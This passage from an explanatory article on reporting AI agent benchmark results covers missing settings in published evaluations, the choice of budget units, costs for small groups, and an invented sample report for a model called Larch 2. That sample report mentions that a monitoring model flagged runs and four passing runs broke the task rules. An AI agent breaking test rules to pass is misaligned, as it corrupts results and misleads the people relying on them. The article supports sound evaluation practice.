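| Whether the model had tools | 5.6 |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2 |

The share that stated every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. The audit doesn't cover ML research tests as such, but programming, the closest field, did only slightly better than average, at 2.4%.

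An incomplete description doesn't make a result wrong, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any tests. But about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. The audit includes a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for reporting the missing details.

### Which unit to use

The unit used to match agents' budgets can determine which agent looks better. In this invented example, two agents each solve 40% of the tasks.

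| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per run | 2 million | 20 million |
| Price per million tokens | $15 | $0.30 |
| Model fees per run | $30 | $6 |
| Hours per run | 3 | 8 |

Agent A is more efficient in tokens and hours, and Agent B in dollars. Real prices differ even more. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, a million input tokens cost $15 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

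Measuring effort in tokens favours large models that do a lot with each token, however expensive those tokens are. Providers also count tokens differently, and evaluators have to decide which model calls to include. McFadyen and colleagues counted the tested model's input, output and reasoning tokens, but not those of the model that judged its answers.

Measuring effort in dollars favours cheap models, and the figures go out of date when prices change. A developer's own cost may be well below the public price. If evaluators also report token counts, as Kapoor and colleagues do, anyone can recalculate the cost later.

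Time limits in hours favour models on fast servers and scaffolds that run many tasks in parallel, and they are hard to convert into other units. To compare published limits, McFadyen and colleagues checked how many tokens their own runs had used by the time each limit would have applied. For TerminalBench, 3.3 hours came to about 7.3 million tokens, but a faster model would use more in the same time.

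Counting attempts favours agents that do more in each one. A single attempt might mean one program or a whole day of search.

Engineer-weeks are the most direct measure of tuning, but they favour teams that start with a mature scaffold, because the months other people spent building it don't count. They also leave out any tuning that AI agents did. How many versions a team tried, and on which tasks, is easier to verify and more useful for spotting over-tuning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends recording what changed in each version, why, and how it affected the results. Its guide does not cover agent tests, though the Network notes that many of the practices apply to them.

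Any unit used to compare effort will make someone's results look better, so evaluators should publish the raw quantities (tokens, GPU hours, elapsed hours, attempts and versions tried) and let readers convert them.

### Can small groups afford this?

Running one agent on eight general benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in model fees, according to Ndzomga. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that the cost of a single benchmark run on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard varies by four orders of magnitude. ML research tests also need GPUs. Running MLE-bench's 75 competitions with three seeds, at 24 hours per run, takes 5,400 machine hours, and few small groups could repeat that at several budgets.

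Evaluators can use their longest runs to measure how scores change with the inference budget. At each smaller budget, they can save the submission that the agent would have made and grade it afterwards. These scores may differ from those of separate, shorter runs, because agents may pace themselves for the longer limit.

Extending a curve can be cheap as well. If the evaluator saves the state of each run, only those that hit the cap need to continue. When a share u of runs hit a cap of B tokens, doubling the cap adds at most

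u · B

tokens per run on average. With TerminalBench's 13.2% and 10 million tokens, that is 1.3 million, whereas starting every run again could use up to 20 million.

Using fewer tasks also saves money, but the choice of tasks can affect the results. MLE-bench's 22 easiest competitions need only 1,584 machine hours for three seeds, yet several leading scaffolds have the same medal rate on them. A curve based on these competitions might therefore look flat while agents were still improving on harder ones. A random sample from all difficulty levels would be safer.

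AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs, but it isn't yet clear whether this is possible. Meanwhile, a group that can test only one budget can state its cap and how many runs hit it. This will show readers whether the budget was too small, though it won't replace a curve.

### An example report

Evaluators should report more than the technical settings. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that they also state the purpose of a test and any conflicts of interest. It advises them to withhold some test data so that future models aren't trained on it. The report below combines these points for an invented model, Larch 2.

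| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate what a well-funded team could get from Larch 2 on ML engineering tasks, not to rank models |
| Model | Snapshot of 12 October 2026, through the developer's own service, at high reasoning effort and temperature 1 |
| Test dates | 9 to 20 November 2026 |
| Tasks | 30 private tasks. The agent passes if its trained model matches an expert's result on hidden data |
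| Scaffold | Tree search with public code. It summarises old context after 150,000 tokens and prompts the agent to continue if it stops within six hours |
| Tuning | Two engineers for three weeks. They tried 18 versions, all on 12 separate practice tasks, where the final version passed 38% of runs. No changes after the first test run |
| Limits per run | 40 million tokens (input, output and reasoning) and 24 hours, including thinking time. The agent knows both limits |
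| Environment | One H100, and internet access with a filter for pages about the tasks. The agent sees validation scores but no test scores |
| Runs | Five seeds per task, 150 runs in all. The agent picks its final submission |
| Cheating | A second model checked every run, and staff read those it flagged. Four passing runs broke the rules and count as failures |
| Average use | 24 million tokens and 16 GPU hours per run |
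| Cost | $24 in model fees and $40 for the GPU per run, or $9,600 in total, at November 2026 prices |
| Conflicts of interest | The evaluators built the scaffold. They received no money from the model's developer |
| Withheld | The task descriptions and hidden data |

The results at each budget come from the same 150 runs.

| Tokens allowed | Runs passed (%) | Tasks passed in at least two runs |
|---|---|---|
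| 5 million | 12 | 5 |
| 10 million | 20 | 9 |
| 20 million | 28 | 12 |
| 40 million | 34 | 14 |

The 95% interval for the final pass rate is wide (21% to 47%), mostly because there are only 30 tasks. Counting the four rule-breaking runs as passes would raise the rate to 37%. With the same limits, Larch 2 passed 22% of runs in a plain ReAct loop, an elicitation gap of 12 points relative to the tuned scaffold.

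The last doubling of the budget added six points and two tasks, so 40 million tokens is not yet enough to show where the model's reach stops. The token or time limit ended 54 runs, 39 of which had not passed. Since 51 runs did pass, relaxing both limits could raise the rate to at most

(51 + 39) / 150 = 60%.

In 60 runs, at least one submission would have passed, so perfect selection would have given a score of 40% without any extra budget. A fair headline would be that Larch 2 passes about a third of these tasks with six engineer-weeks of tuning and up to 40 million tokens per run, and that its score was still rising at that token limit.
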